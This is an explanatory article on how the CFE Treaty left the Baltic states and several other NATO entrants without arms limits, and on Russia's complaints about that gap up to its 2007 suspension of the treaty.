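# The Baltic States and Other NATO Entrants Outside the CFE Treaty

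## What the CFE Treaty limited and which NATO members it did not cover

The sixteen members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It capped the tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons that each alliance could keep in Europe, and it let the parties inspect one another's forces. It entered into force on 9 November 1992, after both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Estimates of the weapons that the parties scrapped because of the treaty range from 50,000 to more than 70,000, depending on the years counted, according to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

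Since 1999 NATO has admitted sixteen countries, ten of which never belonged to the CFE Treaty. The ten include Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which border Russia, and Russia complained for years that NATO could put any number of tanks there without breaking a rule. Such territory is a coverage gap, because it is near the parties but the treaty does not limit the forces that the host or its allies keep there. An agreed limit on the computing power for training advanced AI (a compute cap) would have a similar gap if countries with large data centres stayed out.

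### Five kinds of weapon and two equal ceilings

The treaty limited five categories of weapon, which diplomats call treaty-limited equipment. It did not limit warships or nuclear weapons, and the parties dealt with troop numbers in a separate political agreement in 1992. The definitions and figures below come from *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's printing of the text.

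| Category | What counted, in short | Ceiling for each group | Most that one state could hold | Flank zone ceiling for each group (active units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Armoured vehicles of 16.5 tonnes or more, unladen, with a fully turning gun of at least 75 mm | 20,000 | 13,300 | 4,700 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Infantry carriers, infantry fighting vehicles, and other vehicles of 6 tonnes or more with a gun of at least 75 mm | 30,000 | 20,000 | 5,900 |
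| Artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm or more | 20,000 | 13,700 | 6,000 |
| Combat aircraft | Armed aeroplanes and their reconnaissance versions, but not primary trainers | 6,800 | 5,150 | None |
| Attack helicopters | Helicopters with guided weapons and an integrated aiming system | 2,000 | 1,500 | None |

The third column holds the group ceilings, the core of the bargain. Each alliance formed a "group of States Parties", and both groups got the same allowance although the eastern side had started with far more. The members of a group then divided the allowance among themselves. Each state notified all the others of a maximum for its own holdings, and once a group had used up its ceiling, one member could raise its maximum only if another member of the same group lowered its own. The one-state limit stopped any single country from holding much more than a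 third of all the equipment in Europe, a rule that in 1990 can only have had the Soviet Union in view. (For tanks the figure works out at almost exactly a third of the two groups' total. For aircraft and helicopters it is nearer 38 percent.)

The treaty's limits applied only to weapons inside its area of application, which was the parties' land territory in Europe from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, except for part of south-eastern Turkey. American tanks in Bavaria counted, but American tanks in Texas and Soviet tanks in Siberia did not. Any European country that was not a party was therefore outside the area. Sweden, Finland, Switzerland, Austria, Yugoslavia and Albania were outside it from the start, which caused little concern in 1990 because none of them belonged to either alliance.

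Within the area, the negotiators drew nested zones for ground equipment. The innermost covered Germany, the Benelux countries, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and each group could keep no more than 7,500 tanks in active units there. This thinned out the armies where they faced each other. Lachowski (2002), in *The Adapted CFE Treaty and the Admission of the Baltic States to NATO*, explains that the flank zone was meant to stop equipment removed from the centre from piling up at the northern and southern edges, opposite the states on the rim. The flank zone covered Norway and Iceland in the north, Greece, Bulgaria, Romania and the Turkish part of the area in the south, and four Soviet military districts, including the Leningrad district, which borders Estonia and Latvia.

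Russia came to resent the flank zone more than any other part of the treaty. After 1991, Russia and Ukraine were the only countries with limits on where they could put equipment inside their own borders, according to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty and the Adapted CFE*. The parties shrank the zone in 1996 to partly address Russia's complaint.

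To show that it was keeping to the limits, each party sent the others a yearly account of its equipment and where it was, and had to accept a quota of inspections. Disputes went to the Joint Consultative Group in Vienna, which included all the parties and decided by consensus.

### Why no new country could join

The 1990 treaty had no accession clause, and Article XXII provided for ratification only by the states listed in the preamble. Lachowski attributes this to the treaty's design as a deal between two blocs. One group consisted of named signatories of the Warsaw Treaty, and the other of named signatories of the Brussels or Washington treaty. A neutral state fitted neither group. A new ally of either side would have needed a share of the ceiling that existing members had already divided, or a higher ceiling for its side, which would have made the two sides' limits unequal.

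The treaty's membership changed when member states broke up. At Oslo in June 1992, the parties agreed to count eight former Soviet republics in the eastern group in place of the Soviet Union. The three Baltic states were not among them, because the parties had accepted in October 1991 that the area of application did not include them. The Czech Republic and Slovakia later took Czechoslovakia's place, which brought the number of parties to 30. The parties noted in the Oslo final document that the Warsaw Treaty was no longer in force and that some members of the eastern group had never signed it, but they kept the group because the CFE Treaty's numerical limits depended on it.

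The treaty had no accession clause, so each new country would have had to be admitted by amendment. This was possible in principle, but Article XX required all 30 parties to approve an amendment, and each then had to ratify it, so any one of them could have blocked an admission.

The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), signed at a summit of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in Istanbul, removed the definition of the two groups. Each state would instead have a national ceiling on its own holdings in all five categories, and a territorial ceiling on the tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery on its soil, whoever owned them. Lachowski lists Germany's national ceiling as 3,444 tanks and its territorial ceiling as 4,704, which left room for 1,260 allied tanks even if Germany held its full national allowance.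 Poland's two ceilings were both 1,730, so it could host foreign tanks for long only by keeping fewer of its own. Any OSCE state with territory between the Atlantic and the Urals could ask to join. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified the adapted treaty, but it never entered into force because the NATO states would not ratify it until Russia met its Istanbul commitments, the pledges it had made in 1999 about its forces in Georgia and Moldova. The 1990 treaty therefore stayed in effect, with its two groups and no provision for other states to join.

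### Two different gaps

When Russia gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023, the first reason it listed was that NATO had admitted new states without matching changes to the treaty's membership or its two groups. Verdragenbank's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the record the Dutch government keeps as the treaty's depositary, contains the text of the notice. The unchanged membership and the unchanged groups are separate problems, though writers on the subject often treat them as one.

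Some NATO entrants, most famously the Baltic states, were not parties to the CFE Treaty. The treaty set no ceilings for them, did not require them to provide data, and gave CFE inspectors no right to visit.

Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Bulgaria and Romania were parties to the CFE Treaty both before and after they joined NATO. They had equipment ceilings, reported their holdings and received inspectors. But the parties never revised the treaty's two groups of states, so a Polish tank in 2005 still counted toward the same 20,000-tank limit as a Russian one. Article XXI allowed any party to call an extraordinary conference if another announced that it would change sides, but it did not specify what should happen next. Russia argued that NATO was in substance breaching its group ceiling.

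If the United States had moved a tank battalion to Poland in 2005, the tanks would have counted against the western group's ceilings, and Russia could have asked to inspect them, because Poland lay in the treaty's area of application. The same tanks in Estonia, which lay outside that area, would not have counted against any ceiling.

The table lists all sixteen entrants. The last column shows any other agreed limit on the size of each country's own forces. The personnel ceilings in that column are the political limits agreed in 1992, and the Florence Agreement is a 1996 arms control agreement among former Yugoslav states.

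| Country | Joined NATO | Status under the CFE Treaty | Other agreed limit on its forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 1999 | Party, eastern group | Personnel ceiling |
| Hungary | 1999 | Party, eastern group | Personnel ceiling |
| Poland | 1999 | Party, eastern group | Personnel ceiling |
| Bulgaria | 2004 | Party, eastern group, flank zone | Personnel ceiling |
| Romania | 2004 | Party, eastern group, flank zone | Personnel ceiling |
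| Slovakia | 2004 | Party, eastern group | Personnel ceiling |
| Estonia | 2004 | Outside | None |
| Latvia | 2004 | Outside | None |
| Lithuania | 2004 | Outside | None |
| Slovenia | 2004 | Outside | None |
| Albania | 2009 | Outside | None |
| Croatia | 2009 | Outside | Florence Agreement (410 tanks) |
| Montenegro | 2017 | Outside | Florence Agreement (77 tanks) |
| North Macedonia | 2020 | Outside | None |
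| Finland | 2023 | Outside | None |
| Sweden | 2024 | Outside | None |

The ten NATO members outside the treaty are outside it for different reasons. The Baltic states left the treaty's area when they regained independence. Graef points out that Albania and Yugoslavia did not take part in the talks because neither was in the Warsaw Pact at the time. Yugoslavia's successor states therefore had no treaty membership to inherit. Finland and Sweden were non-aligned.

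Nine of NATO's 31 members were outside the treaty when Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023. Verdragenbank lists 30 parties, including Russia. Eight of them are former Soviet republics that do not belong to NATO, which leaves 22 allies, the same number the Arms Control Association gives for January 2007. Graef names six allies outside the treaty at the time of the 2010 and 2011 talks (the three Baltic states, Slovenia, Albania and Croatia). Montenegro, North Macedonia and Finland joined NATO later, bringing the total to nine. Sweden's entry in March 2024 raised it to ten of 32, but by then most of the allies that were parties had given notice that they were suspending the treaty.

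Nine of NATO's 31 members were outside the treaty, but that count probably overstates their military weight. Only four of the nine border Russia: Finland, Estonia, Latvia and, through the exclave of Kaliningrad, Lithuania. The lack of a limit on Montenegro's forces was never likely to worry Russian military planners.

### What covered the outsiders instead

Croatia and Montenegro did have legal ceilings under the Florence Agreement, formally the Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control, which grew out of the Dayton settlement that ended the Bosnian war. The Office of the High Representative's *Agreement on Regional Stabilization*, the Dayton annex on which it was based, set the proportions at 75 percent of a common baseline for the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and 30 percent each for Croatia and for Bosnia and Herzegovina. This allowed Yugoslavia 1,025 tanks and the other two 410 each. When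 Montenegro became independent, it took 77 tanks from the Yugoslav allowance and Serbia kept 948.

In *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans*, Djokic (2025) writes that the Florence negotiators adopted the CFE Treaty's five weapons categories and most of its mechanisms, but counted artillery from 75 mm upward and set no zones. The parties had destroyed 10,292 weapons by the agreement's 25th anniversary, according to the Croatian Foreign Ministry's *The Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control* (2021), and Djokic found that they were still carrying out the agreement in full.

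The Florence agreement closes the coverage gap only partly at most. Its ceilings apply to weapons the four parties own, so those of an American or German brigade in Croatia would not count. Russia takes part only as an observer, with no ceiling of its own and no inspection quota. The other NATO entrants from the region lacked even this partial coverage. Slovenia stayed out of the agreement, and in 2002 Lachowski described Albania and Macedonia as in a "no-arms-control limbo".

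All the NATO entrants outside the CFE Treaty took part in the Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement among the OSCE states to exchange military information and allow visits to military sites. It does not limit the size of armed forces. Lachowski took his figures for the Baltic states' equipment from the returns they had filed under the 1999 version. Their neighbours could therefore see roughly what they had before they joined NATO, but no rule limited how much equipment they, or any ally they might invite in, could have later. Russia later stopped supplying its own data, which Graef reports it confirmed publicly in March 2023.

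## Why the Baltic states left the treaty area and would not join before NATO membership

When the Soviet Union signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990, it ruled Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and kept large forces in all three. It recognised their independence in September 1991, after the failed coup in Moscow. The treaty had not yet entered into force, and Soviet tanks that it was meant to limit were now in three independent countries that had not signed it. On 8 October, Sam Nunn and John Warner, the senior members of the US Senate's Armed Services Committee, wrote to ask the Secretary of State whether the treaty was still viable and what would happen to that equipment.

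The 22 signatories settled the question ten days later in Vienna, and the chairman of the Joint Consultative Group recorded their agreement in a short statement. The Senate Armed Services Committee's record of the hearings that followed, *Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* (1991), reproduces the statement in full.

### The statement of 18 October 1991

The signatories acknowledged in the opening clause that, "in view of the sovereignty" of the three states, the area of application did not include their territories. This was arguably just a consequence of independence, since the Baltic states were not parties to the treaty and no longer belonged to a state that was.

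On its own, that clause would have let the Soviet Union keep any number of tanks in Latvia without counting them. The Soviet representative therefore made a binding declaration, which the chairman copied into his statement. Under the declaration, the Soviet Union would treat all its equipment in the three states as subject to the treaty, report it among its own holdings, and count it toward the number of weapons it had to scrap.

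The declaration applied to any equipment present in the Baltic states "on or after 19 November 1990", the day the treaty was signed, so Moscow could not reduce the amount it had to count by moving equipment out before the treaty took effect. The Soviet Union also applied its June 1991 pledge to this equipment. That pledge had ended a dispute over whether weapons in its naval infantry and some other units counted under the treaty.

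The parties therefore counted Soviet forces in the Baltic states by owner, regardless of location. A Soviet tank in Riga counted toward the limits on the eastern group and on the Soviet Union, just as a tank in Minsk did. The State Department confirmed this in written answers to the senators.

The other 21 signatories made matching statements. All of them then acknowledged that inspecting the equipment would require the consent and cooperation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The State Department told the senators that the treaty did not bind the three, and that it could not yet predict whether they would accept all the duties of an ordinary host country. In early talks, Baltic leaders had seemed willing to let inspectors in, and they had little reason to refuse, since the inspectors would be counting an army the Baltic leaders wanted to leave.

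The signatories agreed that the statement would not set a precedent, and they applied it only to Soviet equipment. If they had agreed to count any party's equipment on Baltic soil against that party's limits, American or German tanks in Estonia would have counted after 2004, and only the Baltic states' own small forces would have had no limit. That would have prevented much of the later gap in coverage. But in October 1991 NATO membership for the three states was a remote prospect, and the signatories were trying to save a treaty that most of them had not yet ratified.

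### Who excluded whom

Lachowski writes that the three states "formally dissociated themselves" from the treaty regime in October 1991. But the chairman's statement is an agreement among 22 other governments, with no Baltic signature, and someone who read only that statement might conclude that the parties had removed the three countries.

Other official papers from the time support Lachowski. The State Department wrote that one or more of the Baltic states might eventually take part, and that the treaty would then automatically cover all equipment on their territory, whether their own or another participant's. British officials visiting Estonia on 13 and 15 October, just before the signatories reached their agreement, discussed the CFE Treaty there. In December a Foreign Office minister, Mark Lennox-Boyd, told Parliament that it was for the Baltic states to decide whether to accede (Hansard,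 1991).

The State Department told the senators that an independent Ukraine with significant amounts of treaty equipment would almost certainly have to join, but it made no such demand of the Baltic states. Ukraine was about to inherit a very large army, while the Baltic states had practically no heavy weapons of their own, and the Soviet declaration covered all the others on their soil. So the three governments chose to stay out, and the parties could accept that choice with almost no loss to themselves.

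Lennox-Boyd made joining sound easier than it was, because the treaty had no accession clause. The eight former Soviet republics joined as successors to the Soviet Union, and the Baltic governments would not join on that basis.

### Restored states and foreign troops

The Soviet Union occupied and annexed the three countries in 1940, but the United States and most other Western governments never recognised the annexation as lawful. In 1991 the Baltic governments argued that the pre-war republics had continued to exist in law. On this view they were restored states, and treaties that Moscow had signed for their territory did not bind them. Nunn and Warner accepted the premise when they wrote of the "reestablishment of full, legal independence".

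Much depended on this claim, including the argument that Soviet troops had no right to be in the Baltic states. The eight former Soviet republics that joined the CFE Treaty first met in Tashkent in May 1992 to divide the Soviet Union's weapons allowance among themselves. A Baltic government that took a share would have presented itself as an heir to the army it called an occupier. It would also have joined the eastern group, alongside Russia.

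The Soviet troops were the more urgent worry. Lachowski explains that the Baltic states feared taking part in the treaty would legitimise a prolonged Soviet military presence and Soviet influence in the region. The treaty had a regular category for forces that one party stationed on another's territory, such as the American army in West Germany, and it gave the host country duties during inspections of those forces. If Latvia had joined while Soviet units were still there, it would have become their host. Moscow could then have described them as ordinary stationed forces, declared and inspected under a treaty that Latvia had accepted.

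Membership would still have given the Baltic states an extra legal complaint against the Russian troops, because Article IV allowed a party to station forces on another party's territory only with that party's agreement. But the right to refuse apparently had little effect in practice. Moldova joined in 1992 with Russian troops on its soil and still had them in 1999, when Russia promised at Istanbul to withdraw them.

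The Baltic states, which were outside the treaty, got Russian troops out sooner. The last troops left Lithuania on 31 August 1993, and Estonia and Latvia on 31 August 1994, although Russia kept operating an early-warning radar at Skrunda in Latvia until 1998 under a separate agreement. Bilateral negotiations and Western pressure brought about the withdrawals. There is little reason to credit the Baltic states' decision to stay out of the CFE Treaty, but it does not seem to have harmed them up to this point.

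After August 1994, the parties had no Russian equipment left to count under the 1991 statement. With the troops gone, the fear of legitimising them no longer applied either, so the Baltic states must have had other reasons for staying out after that date.

### The Pskov decision of 1996

Even outside the treaty, the Baltic states gained something from the flank zone's limits on Russian forces in the Leningrad military district. Lachowski notes that Estonia and Latvia benefited most. But none of the three Baltic states had a vote on whether to change the limits.

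At the treaty's first review conference, in Vienna in May 1996, the parties removed Pskov oblast, the Russian region next to Estonia and Latvia, from the flank zone. The limit on Russian armoured combat vehicles there rose from 180 to 600. The change surprised the Baltic governments, which saw it as a major deterioration in their security. Their countries lie between Pskov and the heavily armed exclave of Kaliningrad.

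On 3 June, three days after the conference ended, Latvia's foreign minister, Valdis Birkavs, complained about the change to the treaty: "The Baltics are to some extent sacrificed for the benefit of general interest." Latvia had not joined the treaty but did not want to lose it. Birkavs called it very fragile and warned that the Baltic position would be worse if it were not extended.

Leaving the treaty area probably hurt the Baltic states mainly by reducing their influence. Russia does not seem to have made quick use of the higher limit in Pskov. Lachowski's figures for 2002 show 103 armoured combat vehicles in the whole Leningrad district, fewer than the old limit had allowed in Pskov alone. But the parties worked by consensus, so an Estonian or Latvian delegate could in principle have held up the Pskov change. It is less clear that either country would have dared to, because the United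 States and its allies wanted the agreement with Russia, and the Baltic states wanted those same allies to admit them to NATO. Still, a member with a veto can usually get something in return for not using it, and the Baltic states had no such leverage in 1996.

### Why they would not join first

Having learned from Pskov, the Baltic governments closely followed the negotiations on the adapted treaty, which began in 1997, and lobbied individual parties to make sure that the new regime would be open to them as candidates for NATO. Estonia and Lithuania were especially active, while Latvia seemed less decided. Joining the treaty would have given all three states a much better view of what Russian forces were doing near their borders, but Lachowski reports that they feared it might reduce their chances of joining NATO.

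Russian diplomacy in those years gave them grounds for the fear. In September 1997 Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin proposed measures to build military confidence in the region, on land and at sea, and Russia wanted the Baltic states to stay out of NATO in return. In December President Boris Yeltsin offered to cut Russian forces in the area. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Polite but Cautious Response in Baltic Capitals*, the three governments welcomed the offer but called existing Russian force levels clearly excessive and asked "how much and where" Russia would cut. Estonia and Latvia wanted the cuts to include Pskov, and Lithuania wanted Russia to demilitarise Kaliningrad. All three also restated their Western orientation. They had just been invited to Washington to sign a charter with the United States, intended partly to help them qualify for NATO.

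The Baltic states did accept smaller arrangements without those drawbacks. Lithuania, for instance, exchanged diplomatic notes with Russia that gave it some insight into military activities in Kaliningrad beyond what the Vienna Document required. Lachowski writes that the Baltic states saw these bilateral deals as a substitute for the inspections and data that CFE membership would have provided.

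In 2002, as NATO prepared to invite the three Baltic states at its Prague summit in November, Russia demanded that they accept CFE limits before NATO admitted them. Their governments refused. They argued that joining an alliance and joining an arms control treaty were separate matters, and that Russia had made the demand to discourage Western support for their membership. They added that the question was irrelevant for the time being because the adapted treaty was not in force.

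Entry into force was a real obstacle. The 1990 treaty was closed to new members and the adapted treaty was still awaiting ratification, so no Baltic government could have done what Russia was asking in the time available, even if it had wanted to.

Every party to the adapted treaty, including Russia, would have had to approve any new member. If the Baltic states had needed to join the treaty before NATO, Russia could have kept them out of NATO by withholding its approval or attaching conditions they could not accept. Lachowski, who broadly favoured Baltic accession, expected Russia to use this power to impose conditions. The risk of a Russian veto seems to be the best argument the Baltic states had for joining NATO first, and it holds even if Russia was sincerely worried about its border. Lachowski judged their firmness to be partly a negotiating tactic, but he also found it understandable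 for historical and military reasons.

All three Baltic states declared that they were willing to join the adapted treaty once it was in force, though some committed themselves more firmly than others.

Latvia's prime minister, Andris Berzins, went furthest toward committing to join, saying in August 2002 that once Latvia was in NATO it would "simply be obliged to join this treaty". In September President Valdas Adamkus said that Lithuania would sign when the treaty came into force and was open to all democratic countries in Europe. In late November, a week after the Prague summit, the Lithuanian foreign minister added the condition that accession must not damage the country's national interests. Estonia was the most guarded. A senior foreign ministry official said in July that the country was "seriously considering" joining in future.

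These were remarks to news agencies, not commitments to the treaty's parties, and they left the Baltic states free to change their minds. All three made them before or just after being invited to join NATO, when they had an interest in sounding reasonable. Lachowski thought in 2002 that the only open questions were when and how the Baltic states would re-enter conventional arms control, and he expected them to be the first of the new NATO candidates to accede. The adapted treaty never entered into force, so the three states could not have kept their promises, whether or not they were sincere.

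### Limits on Russia and none on themselves

One objection is that the flank zone restricted Russian forces next door while the Baltic states accepted no restrictions in return. That description is correct, and Lachowski, who sympathised with them, says plainly that they enjoyed the benefits.

Whether it was unfair for the Baltic states to benefit from CFE limits without accepting any themselves depends on the period. Between 1991 and 1994 they had unwanted foreign troops on their soil, and it is hard to see them as getting a free ride. From 1994 to 2004 they were small countries outside any alliance, with forces that Lachowski calls almost non-existent next to the Russian units nearby. A ceiling on their forces would have restricted practically nothing. Finland, which had a much larger army and a long border with the same Russian military district, was outside the treaty too. The benefit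 was also insecure, since the parties raised the Pskov limit without consulting Latvia or Estonia.

The objection is much stronger from March 2004, when the three states joined NATO. After that, the main issue was the forces their allies might send. Russia was still carrying out the treaty, while allied equipment in the Baltic states was under no legal limit. The Baltic states could fairly reply that they had offered to accept limits and had no treaty to join. But they now belonged to an alliance whose governments were refusing to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia met its Istanbul commitments, and they shared some responsibility for that condition even though they had not created it.

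This lasted less than four years, because Russia stopped implementing the treaty in December 2007. After that, Russia accepted no CFE limits either, so the Baltic states no longer benefited from limits they did not share. The charge is therefore strong for 2004 to 2007 but fairly weak for the years before and since.

### From conditional pledges to refusal

By 2026 Lithuania had moved far from Adamkus's promise to sign. On 10 November, American, Ukrainian and Russian negotiators were meeting in Abu Dhabi and reportedly might discuss long-term European security. Foreign Minister Kęstutis Budrys said it was "fundamentally unacceptable" for Lithuania to consider returning to the era of the CFE Treaty, as quoted in Daily Baltic's *Budrys says Russia must not dictate NATO forces in the region* (2026). He objected to any deal that let Moscow influence which troops were stationed in and around Lithuania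 while Russia did as it liked at home. He said limits on allied forces in or near Lithuania would have existential consequences for the country. The government's programme rules out any restriction on deploying weapons there.

A literal return to the CFE era would suit Lithuania rather well. The treaty never limited forces on Lithuanian soil, and while Russia observed it, Russia could not do whatever it wanted on its own territory, because it had to stay under force ceilings and admit inspectors. Budrys was evidently thinking of a new agreement that covered the Baltic states and that Russia might stop observing, as it did with the CFE Treaty in 2007. That makes his fear easier to understand, because a limit on allied troops in Lithuania would take effect immediately and would be slow and politically difficult to reverse if Russia broke the agreement.

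Budrys did not reject talks on European security altogether. According to Daily Baltic, he wanted them to follow a ceasefire in Ukraine, agreement on peace terms and security guarantees for Kyiv, and he insisted that Lithuania take part. His demand that Lithuania be included recalls 1996.

Estonian ministers took an equally hard line that month, though on negotiations with Russia in general rather than on weapons limits. Prime Minister Kristen Michal said on 12 November that Europe had fallen into a trap by agreeing to discuss regional security in the talks on Ukraine, and that Russia should have no part in deciding Europe's future security architecture. The Russian newspaper Izvestia relayed his remarks from the Financial Times in *Премьер Эстонии Михал назвал обсуждение безопасности Европы ловушкой* (Ревтов, 2026). A week later Foreign Minister Margus Tsahkna wrote that there was nothing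 to discuss in Moscow and that Europe should not compromise, according to a Russian state broadcaster's report, *Эстония против поездки представителей Европы в Москву* (Миронов, 2026). Tsahkna also held that only Russia needed to withdraw its troops, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

Latvia, which had made the firmest promise to join in 2002, was asking for more allied forces. The Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Baiba Braže* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Baiba Braže told a delegation led by the American congressman Lou Correa in Riga on 8 October 2026 that a greater US military presence in Latvia was in both countries' interest. A territorial ceiling like those in the adapted treaty could have restricted the heavy weapons such a force would bring.

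## Russia's complaint of an area without limits on its border

Russia began pressing its complaint hard in the summer of 2002, a few months before NATO's Prague summit. In July the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, urged his Lithuanian counterpart to sign the CFE Treaty, according to RFE/RL (2002). *Russia wants troops treaty before NATO* (The Baltic Times, 2002) reports that in October he called the coming enlargement a mistake, but said Russia's "clear and concrete" concern was that the Baltic states had not signed the treaty.

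By 9 December NATO had issued the invitations. Ivanov told a news conference in Moscow that, as defence minister, he worried about only one aspect of enlargement. He did not want "any legal black holes to appear in the northwestern direction", according to Interfax's *Russia holds consultations on admission of Baltic states to NATO*.

This complaint was narrower than opposition to enlargement itself. SIPRI's 2002 review, *Conventional arms control in Europe*, notes that Russia was no longer actively opposing Baltic membership of NATO. The three states could meet Ivanov's objection by accepting ceilings and inspectors, without leaving the alliance. Aleksandr Pikaev of the Carnegie Moscow Center told RFE/RL that NATO had its own reason to want this. Its members said they did not want different security zones inside the alliance, which they would have if Poland was in the treaty and Lithuania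 was not.

In February 2004, a few weeks before the Baltic states joined NATO, Ivanov warned a conference in Munich that the CFE Treaty was fast becoming obsolete and could be scrapped. He compared it to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States had left in 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, NATO at Loggerheads Over Military Bases*. After the three states joined, Russia charged that NATO could now deploy unlimited weaponry beside the Russian border, the Arms Control Association reported.

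### What the Duma attached to ratification in 2004

The State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, at first refused to ratify the adapted treaty until the Baltic states agreed to sign it, but ratified it anyway in 2004. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Wants a Wholly Different Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe*, which is very critical of Moscow, suggests that Russia hoped a ratified treaty would pressure the Baltic states to join.

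The Duma also adopted a statement, which Russia deposited with its ratification of the OSCE adaptation agreement on 6 December 2004. In it, the Duma accused NATO members of inventing pretexts for delay and warned of "so-called grey areas" outside the treaty, primarily Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, where NATO might station troops and weapons.

In 2004 the Duma listed exceptional circumstances in which Russia might take measures affecting the treaty. They included a breach of NATO's 1997 promises of restraint and any deployment that "radically alters the balance of forces" with Russia. The list did not include the existence of grey areas that the treaty did not cover. The Duma treated those areas as a reason to hurry ratification, and threatened measures only over what NATO might do in them.

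Under two other clauses, states that joined later would take on "additional commitments" to limit forces on their territory and accept tighter rules on raising those limits or temporarily exceeding them. Ordinary membership would therefore probably not have satisfied Russia. The Duma also expected negotiations on the terms of accession to begin once the adapted treaty had entered into force. The Baltic governments insisted on the same order, but Russia's leaders set it aside three years later.

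### The six circumstances of 2007

On 26 April 2007 President Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia consider suspending the treaty. In June the parties held an extraordinary conference in Vienna at Russia's request. The head of the Russian delegation, Anatoly Antonov, said that Russia had done everything possible to carry out the treaty and "sometimes even the impossible". He said it had made the largest reductions, respected flank limits that it considered discriminatory, and withdrawn nearly all its forces from abroad, and that NATO had responded by expanding and planning bases close to Russia's borders.

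Antonov then set out six circumstances, which *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Russian Foreign and Security Policy* (Wilcox, 2020) reproduces from the conference documents. *Conventional arms control* (Lachowski, 2008) includes the timetable Russia proposed for restoring the treaty. The table matches each circumstance with the closest demand, though Russia did not pair them itself.

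| Russia's stated circumstance | What Russia wanted, and by when |
|---|---|
| Six former Warsaw Pact states had joined NATO but refused to change treaty groups | Transfer to the western group by 1 October 2007 |
| NATO's enlargement had taken its members over the group limits | Lower limits for the western group, in steps from 1 January to 15 June 2008 |
| Planned American deployments in Bulgaria and Romania would affect the group limits | No further "substantial" deployments abroad, and a draft definition of substantial combat forces by 1 October 2008 |
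| NATO states had not ratified the adapted treaty quickly, as they had promised in 1999 | Entry into force, or provisional application from 1 July 2008 |
| The Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia had not lowered their territorial ceilings as promised | Compliance with the lower ceilings by 15 June 2008 |
| The absence of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania made it harder for Russia to keep its promises of restraint in its north-west | Participation in the western group by 1 October 2007 and accession by 1 March 2008 |

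Russia also demanded an end to the flank limits on its own territory by 15 June 2008. None of the six circumstances mentions those limits, but they were probably the Russian military's main grievance. According to Wilcox, they were the first specific issue that the chief of the General Staff, Yuri Baluyevsky, raised when he addressed the Duma that November.

The Baltic states came last on Antonov's list. They also came last in the Kremlin's July summary of its reasons, as described in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* (Hollis, 2007). The Foreign Ministry gave the subject one sentence in its public statement, which Loshchinin sent to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva (*Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*, 2007). The ministry wrote more about the collapse of the two blocs, the unratified adapted treaty and the limits inside Russia. The coverage gap was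 a real part of Russia's case in 2007, but closing it probably would not have kept Russia in the treaty.

The Baltic deadlines were also unrealistic. In March Russia had suggested that the three states accede to the existing treaty as a goodwill gesture, according to Lachowski. All 30 parties would have had to ratify an amendment to allow this, and Russia was giving them less than nine months from the June conference. The previous large amendment, the adapted treaty, had been awaiting full ratification for almost eight years. However, Russia was offering the Baltic states a place in the western group, so they would not have been grouped with the Soviet successor states.

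Antonov wanted the three Baltic states to "return" to the CFE Treaty, which he said they had quit in 1991. They had never been parties to it, and the Soviet Union itself had agreed in October 1991 that the treaty's area did not include them.

The conference ended without a joint document. Putin signed the suspension decree on 13 July, and NATO (2007) replied three days later that its members had listened to Russia's concerns and suggested a way forward. The suspension took effect on 12 December.

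The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on 150 days' notice but had no provision for suspending it. Antonov argued that the right to withdraw includes the lesser right to suspend. Hollis thought this uncertain, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deals with suspension and withdrawal in separate articles. He also pointed to a domestic reason for Russia to suspend rather than withdraw. Under Russian law, the president could suspend a treaty in urgent cases, subject to parliament's later approval, but could not end one on his own authority.

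### Did the gap make the treaty harmful to Russia?

Russian officials presented their complaint over several years and in many speeches, but the argument about the Baltic states is short:

1. NATO may lawfully put any amount of heavy equipment in the Baltic states.
2. The treaty limits the Russian forces opposite them.
3. Russia has to plan for what NATO's forces can do, because intentions can change.
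4. Therefore the treaty harms Russia.

Russia was right that the treaty did not limit NATO forces in the Baltic states, and NATO's freedom was arguably wider than Russia claimed. If Germany had moved a tank to Latvia, it could have replaced it with another at home without exceeding any ceiling.

NATO's answer was its 1997 promise not to station substantial combat forces permanently in new member states. In May 2007, Russia's representative to the Joint Consultative Group, Mikhail Ulyanov, asked how Russia could count on a pledge that contained no number. A leaked cable from the US Mission to NATO, *May 16 NRC(ACE)* (2007), records the exchange. The American delegate, Jennifer Laurendeau, was reluctant to put numbers into a political document and preferred to discuss actual plans. This did not really answer Ulyanov's question, because plans can change.

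Russian officials weakened their case by citing the Baltic states' own armies. According to The Baltic Times' *Russia blames Baltics for its CFE pullout* (2007), Baluyevsky told the Duma in November 2007 that the three states had increased their armoured vehicles nearly tenfold since 1999, to 431, and tripled their heavy artillery to 320 guns. A Latvian commentator replied that his country's army had three old-fashioned tanks. Even if Baluyevsky's figures were right, 431 vehicles was less than 1.5 percent of what the treaty allowed each group.

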